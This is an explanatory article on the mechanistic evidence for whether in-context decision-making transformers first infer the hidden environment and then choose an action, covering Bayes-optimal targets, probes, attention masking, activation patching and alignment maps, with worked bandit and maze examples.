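# Environment inference and action inference inside decision-making transformers: the mechanistic evidence

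## What these transformers are trained to do, and the two steps they might take

An in-context decision-making transformer is a neural network that adapts its actions to an unfamiliar environment by using a record of what has happened there so far. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it adapts. Researchers have trained such networks to choose between slot machines, find invisible goals in a room and navigate from camera images. These networks use the same architecture as large language models, but their input is states, actions and rewards instead of words.

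Each of these tasks contains facts that the network cannot observe, such as where the goal is or how often a machine pays. Together these facts make up the hidden environment. The network might handle them in two steps. It would first turn the record, or history, into an internal estimate of the hidden environment (environment inference), then use that estimate and the current state to choose an action (action inference). A programmer writing the agent by hand might well do it this way, but good performance doesn't show whether training produces the same design. Answering that requires evidence from the network's internals.

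### Training on many environments

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main example, the decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT. To make one training example, the researcher draws an environment at random from a large family. A policy, which can be random or a learning algorithm, acts in it for a while, and the resulting states, actions and rewards form the history. The researcher then draws a query state, the state in which the network must choose an action, and looks up the best action there, which is easy because the researcher built the environment and knows everything about it. The network is trained to predict that action from the history and the query state.

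The network outputs a probability for each possible action. The loss is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct action. Lee and colleagues sum this loss over every prefix of the history, so that a single network learns to choose an action after any number of interactions, from none to several hundred.

The hidden environment determines the action label, but the network is never given the environment as an input or directly trained to predict it. If the network estimates the goal's location or a machine's payout rate, it does so because the estimate helps it predict the action.

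At deployment, the network is placed in a new environment. In the offline version, it receives a ready-made history and takes its most probable action in every state it visits. In the online version, the history starts out empty, the network samples actions from its output probabilities, and the results of each episode are added to the history for the next. The weights do not change in either case, so all of the adaptation happens inside the forward pass, the computation from input to output.

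Lee and colleagues trained one network on five-armed bandits. A bandit is a choice among several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average, in this case between 0 and 1. On new bandits, the network picked arms about as well as Thompson sampling, a classical Bayesian method. Online, it also performed about as well as the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which deliberately explores arms it has rarely tried, even though no part of the network's training had rewarded exploration.

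Their Dark Room task is closer to what people mean by inferring an environment. The agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid, sees only its own coordinates, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on an invisible goal square. Eighty squares served as goals in training and the other twenty in testing. Given histories of random movement that had collected 1.1 reward on average, the network earned 61.5 in episodes of 100 steps. If the history contained one arrival at the goal, the network took a direct path there. This does look like locating the goal and then planning a route to it.

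A third experiment used ten arms whose average payouts all depended on one hidden two-dimensional vector, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. Lee and colleagues collected the training histories with a version of Thompson sampling that ignores this link. The trained network still used the link, and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that receives the arms' features in advance. It may have learned to estimate the hidden vector, or it may have learned which choice to make given the rewards on each arm, without estimating the vector. The performance curves are consistent with both explanations.

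Lee and colleagues found that performance fell very little when the training labels came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning instead of being the exact best actions. A subtler weakness is that the training histories come from a fixed rule, while the histories at deployment come from the network's own choices. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by having the partly trained network generate about two thirds of the histories in the later part of training. This lowered regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action, including for the DPT architecture. DPT remains in use. *Vintix II* (2026) combines it with a different kind of output head, which generates actions with a flow model, and trains it across several domains at once.

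### Imitating a learner instead

An older method, algorithm distillation, also trains a transformer on histories but gives it a different target. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*) ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved the whole record, from the poor early episodes to the competent later ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the record up to that point. Because the algorithm keeps improving, the transformer has to output actions slightly better than those in its context to predict accurately. On a new task, the transformer improved by trial and error with its weights fixed. It needed a context of about two to four episodes to do this, and a control network that Laskin and colleagues trained only on expert play mostly failed to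 learn in context.

The difference in targets matters a good deal for the two-step account. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) puts both methods into one mathematical framework. In algorithm distillation the label depends on the history and the current state, while in a DPT it depends on the hidden environment and the current state. Lin and colleagues proved that, if the architecture can express the solution and there is enough data, the trained network imitates the average of the label given the history.

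With algorithm distillation, that average is the source algorithm's behaviour. If the source is UCB, the ideal network needs to track how often each arm has been pulled and the rewards it gave, and the target contains no probability over environments. For a DPT, the average label is an average over all the environments consistent with the history. The idea of environment inference is therefore much better grounded for DPTs, because their ideal output includes a probability over environments.

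### Inside the network

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each of which starts as a vector of numbers. In a DPT, each transition (state, action, next state and reward) is one token, and the query state gets its own token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions by adding a weighted mix of information from other tokens to the current one. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately.

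*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard description of how a transformer's parts communicate. Every layer adds its output to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum. The stream does no processing of its own, and information that one layer writes stays available until another layer cancels it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same arrangement in today's language models, though the bandit DPT is much smaller, with four layers of four heads each and vectors of 32 numbers. A final linear map turns the last vector at a position into action probabilities.

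If environment inference is a real step, its result should appear somewhere in this stream before the action does. Two features of the design make this less certain than it sounds.

A transformer can go back to the raw record, because the last position can attend to every earlier transition in every layer. A recurrent network reads its input step by step and keeps only a fixed-size memory, so it has to store whatever it will need later in that memory.

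The other is the order of the tokens. Lee and colleagues put the query state first and the history after it. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so every position in the history has access to the query state. The network can therefore extract from each transition only what is relevant to choosing an action in that state, and it never has to form an estimate of the environment that would work for any query. Lin and colleagues put the current state last, so a general estimate could form before the query arrives.

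### The formula the training aims at

What would a perfectly trained DPT compute? Many different environments can produce the same history. Across the training data, then, the same history and query state turn up with different labels, and the best the network can do is to match their frequencies. Write q(a) for the frequency with which action a is the correct label, given the history and the query state, and p(a) for the network's output. The expected loss is

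−Σₐ q(a) log p(a),

and this is smallest when p equals q. The frequency q has a simple expansion over environments e:

q(a) = Σₑ P(e | history) × P(a is best in the query state | e).

The term P(e | history) is the posterior, the probability of each environment given the history. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior probability of e times the probability that e would have produced the outcomes in the history. The other term links an environment to its best action. If every environment has a single best action, this term is 1 for that action and 0 for any other. Wang and colleagues call the function that minimises the expected loss the Bayes-optimal decision function.

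Only the outcomes of the actions count as evidence in this posterior, not the choice of actions, as long as whoever chose them knew nothing beyond the history. Lee and colleagues call this condition compliance. An expert who knows where the goal is reveals its location by walking towards it, so the network behaved differently at test time when Lee and colleagues mixed expert choices into its training histories. With compliant histories, the ideal function is the same whichever algorithm collected them, provided the algorithms cover the same range of histories.

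Sampling an action from q gives the same distribution as drawing one environment from the posterior and then taking the best action in it. This two-stage procedure is called posterior sampling, and its best-known case is Thompson sampling in bandits. Lee and colleagues proved that a DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling if the network fits its training distribution exactly. For tasks with several steps, they also had to change the training slightly, by giving the network the states and actions of the current episode as well. Without this change, a DPT in effect draws a new environment at every step and might head for one goal and then another, while posterior sampling keeps the same environment for a whole episode. The DPT in their experiments lacks the change, so it only approximates posterior sampling on such tasks.

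The other term of the formula depends on the loss. Cross-entropy suits a short list of actions. For an action that is a number, such as a price, squared error is the common choice, and Wang and colleagues showed that the ideal output then becomes the posterior average of the best actions:

a = Σₑ P(e | history) × (best action in e).

The posterior is the same as before. What multiplies it is now the best action itself, where under cross-entropy it was the probability that a particular action is best. (Under absolute error the ideal output is the posterior median, which is no longer a sum of products, though it uses the same posterior.)

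The change can be drastic, as in an example that Wang and colleagues constructed. A seller faces one of two markets with equal probability. Average demand at price p is 2 − p in one market and 0.8 − 0.2p in the other. The best prices are 1 and 2, respectively, so the averaging rule opens with 1.5. But at 1.5 both markets have an average demand of 0.5 and the same random noise, so the sales don't help identify the market. The posterior stays at one half each, and the seller charges 1.5 forever, losing 0.25 or 0.05 per round, depending on the market. With posterior sampling, the seller would charge 1 or 2, where the two demands differ, and would soon learn which market it is.

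So a transformer that predicts the right action as well as possible can still explore poorly. Wang and colleagues never saw a trained transformer get stuck like this, which they attribute to small deviations from the ideal function that happen to cause some exploration. The example matters for anyone looking inside a network, because two networks with identical environment inference can act quite differently if their training losses require different action inference.

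### Three environments and two arms

A small made-up example shows how much the formula leaves unspecified. There are two arms, each pull is a win or a loss, and there are three equally likely environments. The history is three pulls of arm 1: win, win, loss.

| Environment | Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays | Probability of this history | Posterior | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.44 | 1 |
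| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.11 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.44 | 1 |

Arm 1 is best in A and C, so the probability that it is best is (0.128 + 0.128) / 0.288 = 0.89. A perfectly trained DPT outputs 0.89 for arm 1 and 0.11 for arm 2.

The table gets there in two steps: posterior first, then a sum over the environments that share a best arm. There is a shorter way. For histories that contain only pulls of arm 1, the odds in favour of arm 1 work out to

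2 × 4^(wins − losses).

After two wins and one loss, the odds are 8 to 1, or 0.89 again. A network can match the Bayes-optimal function exactly on every such history by counting wins minus losses, scaling the count and passing it through the output function. This network keeps only one number, although the table has three environments.

Pulls of arm 2 complicate things. The odds for arm 1 become

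4^(w₁ − l₁) × [4^(l₂ − w₂) + 0.625^w₂ × 2.5^l₂],

where w and l count the wins and losses on each arm. Inside the brackets, one term belongs to A and the other to C. A network could compute the two separately and add them, and an observer might then fairly say that it represents both environments. Or it could learn the whole bracket directly as a function of the results on arm 2, as a curve to fit. The outputs would agree, and training scores only the outputs.

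At the moment of choice, the network does not need to represent the difference between A and C, because arm 1 is the right answer in both and any split of the 0.89 between them gives the same action probabilities. The split does matter for later updates. If all of the 0.89 were on A and arm 2 then gave a reward, the probability for arm 1 would fall to 0.67. If it were all on C, the same reward would lower the probability only to 0.83. An agent that stored only the 0.89 could not update correctly, so a recurrent agent has a strong reason to represent A and C separately. A transformer can instead recompute the probabilities from the four counts in the history.

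There is more reason to expect a network to infer its environment in a larger task such as Dark Room than in a bandit, which has only one query state. In Dark Room, the same history can come with any query state on the grid, and the best moves from all those squares together determine where the goal is. A compact estimate of the goal's location would therefore be a simple way to get every move right. The network could also manage without one, because the query token comes first and lets it work out the right move for only the square it is given.

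Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, define a transformer that behaves as a posterior sampler using the same two-part expression, a posterior times a rule from environments to actions. They stress that the definition is purely behavioural, so a network can meet it without explicitly inferring the hidden parameter or maintaining a posterior over it. (The DPTs they trained failed even the behavioural tests.) One network might hold a score for each of A, B and C while another holds a single score for arm 1, and the two could still behave identically on every history. Telling them apart requires examining their activations, either with probes that read quantities out of them or with patches that swap them between runs.

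## What would count as two separate steps, and how to test for them

Probing shows what information the activations contain, and patching shows whether the network uses it. The two-step account makes claims of both kinds, and some of them are much easier to satisfy than others. They come to five conditions, in rising order of strength:

1. A probe can read the hidden environment from the activations.
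2. The environment becomes readable at an earlier layer than the action.
3. The representation of the environment mediates the effect of the history, meaning that the history changes the action only through it.
4. Exchanging this representation between two runs makes the network act as if it were in the other environment.
5. One such exchange changes the action correctly in many different query states.

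A network that goes straight from the history to the action could meet condition 1 by accident, but condition 5 would be very hard for it to meet. The conditions are ranked by strength of evidence, and meeting a stronger one doesn't always imply meeting the weaker ones. For example, a network might fail condition 1 because it stores its estimate in a form that a simple probe can't read, but still meet condition 4.

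### Reading the environment from the activations

To fit a linear probe, the researcher runs the trained network on many histories and saves the residual stream at one layer and position. A linear model then learns to predict a quantity of interest, such as the posterior probability of each environment, from the saved vectors. The network's weights stay fixed. The probe's score on new histories measures how well a linear readout can recover the quantity.

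A probe sometimes succeeds by memorising labels rather than by reading information the network represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that gives each word a fixed random label. The network had no reason to represent these labels, so only the probe can learn them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe may have exploited something irrelevant, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

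Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that such a control barely resembles language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best control probe simply memorises each word's label. A better control reproduces the specific shortcut the researcher is worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. States early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by reading the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control.

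A probe trained to decode a bandit agent's posterior may be decoding only the action. To test for this, the researcher can shuffle the posteriors among histories that give arm 1 about the same probability of being best. If the probe does no better on the real posteriors than on the shuffled ones, it was decoding only the action.

Two more baselines are worth running, and *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) includes both. Darade and Thorat trained 10-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and output the digit in that position when N is written in base B. (For 255 in base 16, the digit in position 1 is 15.) The obvious method is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The networks answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly, and linear probes found every stage of this method. At the token that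 holds D, the probe for Bᴰ explained all of the variance and the probe for N/Bᴰ explained 96%.

A linear model that saw only the raw values of N, B and D explained 25% and 50%, so these quantities were easier to read inside the network. But Darade and Thorat could also read the intermediate quantities in untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training built the representation.

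The raw-input baseline matters even more in a bandit. In the earlier three-environment example, A and C differ only in how often arm 2 pays (0.2 and 0.5). The logarithm of the odds of A against C is

w₂ log 0.4 + l₂ log 1.6,

where w₂ and l₂ count the wins and losses on arm 2. The log-odds for the other pairs are weighted sums of counts as well. Any network that keeps the counts in its residual stream will pass a linear probe for these log-odds, whether or not it ever combines them into an estimate.

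Condition 2 calls for layer-by-layer decoding, in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe at every layer, once for the environment and once for the action, and compares the layers at which the two become accurate. This comparison can fail if a probe is accurate at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B reached its ceiling at every layer because the two tasks it had to distinguish used different words, but interventions worked only in one region of the network.

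In a bandit, the full posterior can never become linearly readable at an earlier layer than the ideal action probabilities. For a fixed query state, those probabilities are sums of posterior probabilities, such as P(A) + P(C) for arm 1. If linear probes can read P(A) and P(C) at some layer, another linear probe can read their sum at the same layer. One way around this limit on linear probes is the logit lens, which applies the network's own output map to earlier layers to find where the action takes the form that the network will output.

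### Cutting the other routes to the action

Mediation means that the history affects the action through the model's estimate of the environment. Since a transformer can always attend to the raw history directly, even a perfect estimate might have no effect on the action. Researchers can test for mediation with attention masking. They set the attention score from one position to another to a huge negative number, which makes its weight zero, and the remaining positions share the attention. If the estimate is complete after layer 3, blocking the last position's access to the history from layer 4 onwards should leave the action unchanged.

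Darade and Thorat masked the attention from the output positions to the token that holds D. N/Bᴰ was most readable at that token at layer 2, but masking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and masking layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%. Masking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35%. Layer 1 reads what layer 0 has written, so the outputs depended mostly on what the token held by the end of layer 0.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar gap in two-layer transformers that complete nested brackets. To choose a closing bracket, the network must identify the latest opening bracket that is still open. Probes could also decode the nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth) and, more weakly, the distance between brackets. Removing the two directions that best encoded distance did not reduce accuracy, while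 removing two random directions reduced it by 20 percentage points on average. But masking the single attention link from each closing bracket to its opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for masking a random link.

The network does use the probe's directions to decide where to attend, even though removing them had no effect in the main experiment. In the appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from the queries and keys, the vectors whose products set the attention weights, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The main experiment may have shown no effect because the probes were fitted to the output of the final layer, which comes after this attention step. When removing readable information has no effect, the network may still have used that information earlier.

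Masking can also miss a route that carries the information. Sharma and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on subject–verb agreement. In three of them, masking one link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried some of the information through its first layer, so it failed only when both layers were masked. A mask that has no effect is therefore weak evidence if other routes are still open. A mask that sharply reduces performance may only have put the network in a state that never occurred in training, which is why the random-link control matters.

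A gentler test of mediation replaces activations with values from other real runs. If a vector represents only the posterior, replacing it with the vector from a different history that has the same posterior should leave the action unchanged. If the action changes, the vector carries something else about the history that the network uses. The reverse test keeps the supposed environment representation and replaces everything around it with activations from histories with other posteriors. The action should again stay the same. This tests condition 3 more directly, because effects through any other route could change the action.

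### Exchanging representations between runs

In activation patching, the researcher saves some activations from a source run, inserts them at the same place in a target run, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the target run's output moves towards the source's output, the patched activations influence that output.

How much a patch can reveal depends on its source. Darade and Thorat patched what the output positions read from the D token. When the source differed only in N or only in B, the network gave its original answer 100% of the time. When it differed only in D, the network gave the source's answer 99.84% of the time. N/Bᴰ depends on all three numbers, so if the output positions had been reading it from the D token, all three swaps should have changed the answer. Instead, they read D from that token and little else. A search for the important attention links found that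 N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the network may still compute the quotient at those positions.

A two-step account of a bandit agent could be wrong in the same way. The posterior might be perfectly readable at the last pull, even though the part of the network that chooses the action uses only the latest reward from that position.

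A model can also use information that a linear probe has trouble reading. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, whose tokens are regions of an image, to count objects. They patched the activation of one object from a two-object image into an image that contained only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but patching had no effect.

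To meet condition 4, however, a patched agent must act as if it were in the other environment, so moving only partway towards the source's behaviour isn't enough. For example, when Huang and Chang patched one object's activation from a three-object image into a one-object image, the answer rose to 2 and never to 3.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, produced a starker mismatch by changing the architecture. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output map with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%, so a failed linear probe cannot rule out environment inference. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a known solution that works with linear readout, and the probe succeeded too.

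Researchers must locate a representation before they can patch it. Sparse autoencoders are one way to search without deciding in advance what to look for. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In a bandit agent, one feature might be active only when environment C is likely.

Such a feature would still need a causal test, because matching a probe doesn't show that a feature affects the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked 16,384 features in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely each matched a probe for truthfulness, and again by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers,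 compared with 6% for 16 features that matched only the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The output was always a valid True or False, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown. On held-out statements, the first two groups were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. Earlier evaluations they review also found that features learned without labels often give weaker control than features learned with them.

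An interchange intervention is a patch with an exact predicted result. The researcher writes down the algorithm that the network supposedly follows, runs it on two inputs, and replaces the value of one variable in the first run with its value from the second. The algorithm's new output is the prediction, which the researcher compares with the patched network's output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that activation patching, resampling and some measures of mediation are all uses of this operation. For a decision-pretrained transformer, the proposed algorithm is Bayes' rule followed by a choice of action, so every prediction is a specific number.

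### A full test on three environments

No one needs to guess what a two-step network should do in the three-environment bandit. These are the exact values for four histories, including what would happen if three wins on arm 2 came next:

| History | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Arm 1 best | Arm 1 best after three more wins on arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1: win, win, loss | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
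| Arm 1: win | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Arm 2: loss | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Arm 1: loss, loss, win | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The test for condition 1 compares a history of win, win, loss on arm 1 with a single loss on arm 2. The action probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.89 and 0.87, but A and C are equally likely after the first history, while A is 1.6 times as likely as C after the second. A probe that recovers this difference is reading something that the immediate choice doesn't need. That might only be the length of the history, so the researcher should add one win and one loss on arm 1 to the shorter one. Both histories are then three pulls long, and the posterior doesn't change because the added pair has probability 0.16 in every environment. The probe must also outperform one that is given only the four counts (wins and losses on each arm).

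For condition 3, a single win on arm 1 has exactly the same posterior as win, win, loss. Swapping the supposed environment representation between these two runs should leave the output at 0.89. (Among histories of the same length, the only ones with equal posteriors are reorderings of the same results.)

Condition 4 predicts that replacing the representation in the win, win, loss run with the one from the loss, loss, win run will lower the probability of choosing arm 1 from 0.89 to 0.33. But a network that only counts wins minus losses would show the same drop, because the swap changes its count from 1 to −1.

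A more revealing experiment exchanges only the balance between A and C. If a run has just seen win, win, loss, and the researcher changes the ratio of A to C from 1:1 to 1.6:1 while keeping their total at 0.89, the action should not change at first. But after three wins on arm 2, the probability of arm 1 should be 0.45 instead of 0.51. In a network that stores counts, importing the other run's loss on arm 2 would immediately raise the probability of arm 1 from 0.89 to 0.96.

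But if the network recomputes its estimate from the raw history, it will output 0.51 whatever the patch did. To prevent this, the researcher has to stop later positions from attending to anything before the third pull, and should first test this mask without a patch. If the network still outputs 0.51, the vector at the third pull contains enough information to produce that output, and the exchange is worth doing. If the output changes, either that position has no complete estimate or the mask has broken the network, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

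The opposite mistake is to patch too much. Replacing the activations at every position of the history in an early layer effectively gives the network a different history, so it acts on that history instead. Likewise, restoring the complete final state at the position where the network makes its choice always restores the choice. Sharma and colleagues make this point about their own patching, which recovered 100% of the correct answers after the second attention layer because the rest of the computation could then only reproduce the original output.

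### Why many query states make a better test

The bandit has only one query state, so any patch that gives arm 1 the right probability passes condition 4, whether the patch encodes the environment or the action. To see a difference, the researcher has to add more pulls and then account for the raw history.

Dark Room, the grid with an invisible goal, illustrates the difference. Suppose one history places the goal in row 7, column 2, and another places it in row 7, column 8. An agent in column 5 of the same row should go west for the first goal and east for the second, so swapping the environment representations should reverse its move. An agent in column 9 should go west for either goal, so the swap should have no effect. For an agent in column 2, replacing the first history's representation with the second's should change the action from staying put to moving east.

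A vector that carried only an action could not produce this pattern. If it came from the run in which the agent stands in column 5 and should go east, it would also push the agent east in column 9, away from both goals. Condition 5 is much stronger than condition 4 because it requires the network to combine the imported information with a query state that played no part in producing it.

The order of the tokens affects how to run the test. When the query comes first, as in Lee and colleagues' design, the researcher should take the vector from a run with one query state and insert it into runs with many other query states. If the network has extracted only the information relevant to the original query, the swap will fail. When the query comes last, as in Lin and colleagues' framework, the researcher can reuse one saved vector across the whole grid.

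Using many query states also makes condition 2 meaningful. The same posterior now leads to different moves in different squares, so a linear probe for the environment no longer reveals the action by itself. Even a network that meets all five conditions might store only its best guess of the goal rather than a full posterior. Testing for this requires histories that leave several goals possible.

### Can a flexible enough map find anything?

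Networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron, so researchers often train a map to find where the variable is represented. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses an invertible map to convert the activation vector into new coordinates. The researcher picks some of these coordinates to stand for the algorithm's variable, swaps them between runs, and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of new swaps for which the network gives the predicted output.

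The map, rather than the network, may be doing the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a map that can be any invertible function can align any network with any algorithm for the same task. The theorem assumes that there are countably many inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the algorithm fits into the network's layers, and that the network solves the task. The proof works roughly like a lookup table. If each hidden state identifies its input completely, the map can assign it whatever value the algorithm's variable should have, and after a swap it can return a state that happens to give the predicted output. With different maps, a researcher could therefore find both a posterior over A, B and C and a counter of wins minus losses in the same bandit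 agent.

In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues could align language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a non-linear map, 100% of the swaps gave the predicted output, even though the models had learned nothing about language. Linear maps were less prone to this problem. In a model with 410 million parameters, their score rose roughly as the model learned the task.

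One defence is to test whether the map generalises. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it failed. Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on this. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can find in it, but they think this explains little unless the map also predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. They also adopt the requirement, from the philosophy of representation, that a representation must be able to be wrong. When a bandit agent chooses poorly, the estimate found inside its network should be wrong in a way that accounts for the choice. A map that only reproduces correct Bayesian answers would fail this test.

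Another defence is to allow only linear maps. Saurez and colleagues argue that we should expect linear representations because parts of a transformer communicate through linear operations, and any feature that such an operation can read must lie in a fixed linear subspace. This argument is stronger for the action, which the network reads out with a final linear map, than for the environment, because the layers in between are non-linear and could use an estimate that no single linear operation can read.

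Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. Swapping the combined coordinate then changes the output as predicted, although the network never connects the two. One case is in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Using a nearly rotational map, the researchers found a variable for carrying the one, and swapping it changed the tens digit as it should. But accuracy was still 98.8% after they deleted the two dimensions involved. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model doesn't use those dimensions.

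They also moved the activations across the whole plane and recorded the outputs. With a genuine feature, the activations for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. With the carrying feature, both groups lay in a neutral region, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

Researchers disagree about the status of such cases. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar effect as an "interpretability illusion", in which a patch connects a direction with no effect on the output to one that is normally dormant. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. The 2026 study's criterion is instead whether the two directions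 are causally unrelated when the network runs normally. This criterion is reasonable, but it is hard to apply without already knowing how the network works.

For decision-making transformers, testing on many query states is a more practical safeguard. A map that matched "the goal is in column 8" to an activation direction encoding "go east" would look perfect when the query state is in column 5 but fail when it is in column 9. The researcher can therefore fit the map on some goals and squares and test it on others, where a lookup table has no entries and pushing the model toward one fixed action is often wrong.

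## A transformer that learns new mazes from its history

The most direct evidence of how a decision-pretrained transformer works internally comes from maze tasks. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained small transformers, with three layers and vectors of 512 numbers, to reach rewards in mazes they had never visited, then studied how the networks did it. They used two kinds of maze inspired by rodent behaviour: a 5 × 5 grid, and a tree whose corridors branch over seven levels from a single root.

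The network receives each location as a sensory code, a vector that stands for what an animal would perceive there, and never receives coordinates. Fang and Rajan used new codes at test, so the network couldn't recognise a place from training. It had to learn from the history which codes belong to neighbouring locations and where the reward is.

The history is a random walk, with one token per step. The query state comes after the history, so whatever the network computes at the history tokens has to serve any query that might follow. Lee and colleagues' DPT puts the query first. Fang and Rajan computed the training loss only at the query token, so training shapes the computation at the history tokens only through that computation's effect on the later decision.

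### Building a map of the grid

The grid has the same shape in every environment, so the network can store that shape in its weights. The codes assigned to the squares and the location of the reward change between environments. The actions make it possible to work out which code belongs to which square, because a step east moves one column to the right in every grid. If a walk goes two steps east and one step north between two codes, the second code belongs two columns to the right of the first and one row up.

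As the history grew longer, the network's internal vectors for the squares took on the arrangement of the grid. The arrangements also lined up across environments, so corresponding squares had similar vectors even though their codes differed. Fang and Rajan found that removing the rewards from the history changed the arrangement only slightly.

That last result supports the two-step account. Without a reward, no move is better than any other, so the geometry must encode where things are in the maze, not just the best action.

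A grid-like picture is easy to overinterpret, though. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* re-examines an experiment in which the language model Llama-3.1-8B reads random walks on a 4 × 4 grid of unrelated words and predicts the next word. After about a thousand words, the model's vectors for the 16 words form a recognisable grid. But giving each word a random vector and then adding the average of its neighbours' vectors produces the same picture without any language model. Switching off the 32 attention heads most involved in recalling what had followed a word earlier also left the grid in place, even though accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40.

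In the maze transformer, this mixing is already in the input, because a token that records a step contains the codes of two neighbouring squares. We should therefore expect some grid-like geometry within a single environment, even from a network that does not need a map. Mixing alone does not explain the alignment across environments, because mixing random codes gives each environment's grid its own arbitrary directions. To give corresponding squares similar vectors, the network has to use something that the environments share, and the actions are the obvious candidate.

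A network can also form a map and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" in a context if it can be decoded there but has no causal effect on the response. They gave open-weight language models random walks on word grids, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two squares down". The models' vectors reflected the grid, but the models mostly failed to apply the rule, reaching at most about 40% accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle.

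These language models learned only to predict text, whereas Fang and Rajan trained their network to act, so using any map it builds can help it do its task.

### From the map to a direction

If the network knows where the query state and the goal are, it can find the direction from one to the other by subtraction. With the query at (x_q, y_q) and the goal at (x_g, y_g), the angle is

θ = atan2(y_g − y_q, x_g − x_q),

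where atan2 is the function that turns a horizontal and a vertical distance into an angle. From column 1, row 1, a goal in column 4, row 3 is three steps east and two steps north, at an angle of about 34 degrees. Moving east or north brings the agent closer. On an open grid the angle is all the agent needs, and it never has to work out a route.

Using probes, Fang and Rajan could decode the quantities needed for this calculation, including the position of the query state and the angle to the goal, by the second layer. Masking attention one layer at a time also suggested that the network compares the query with the goal in the second layer.

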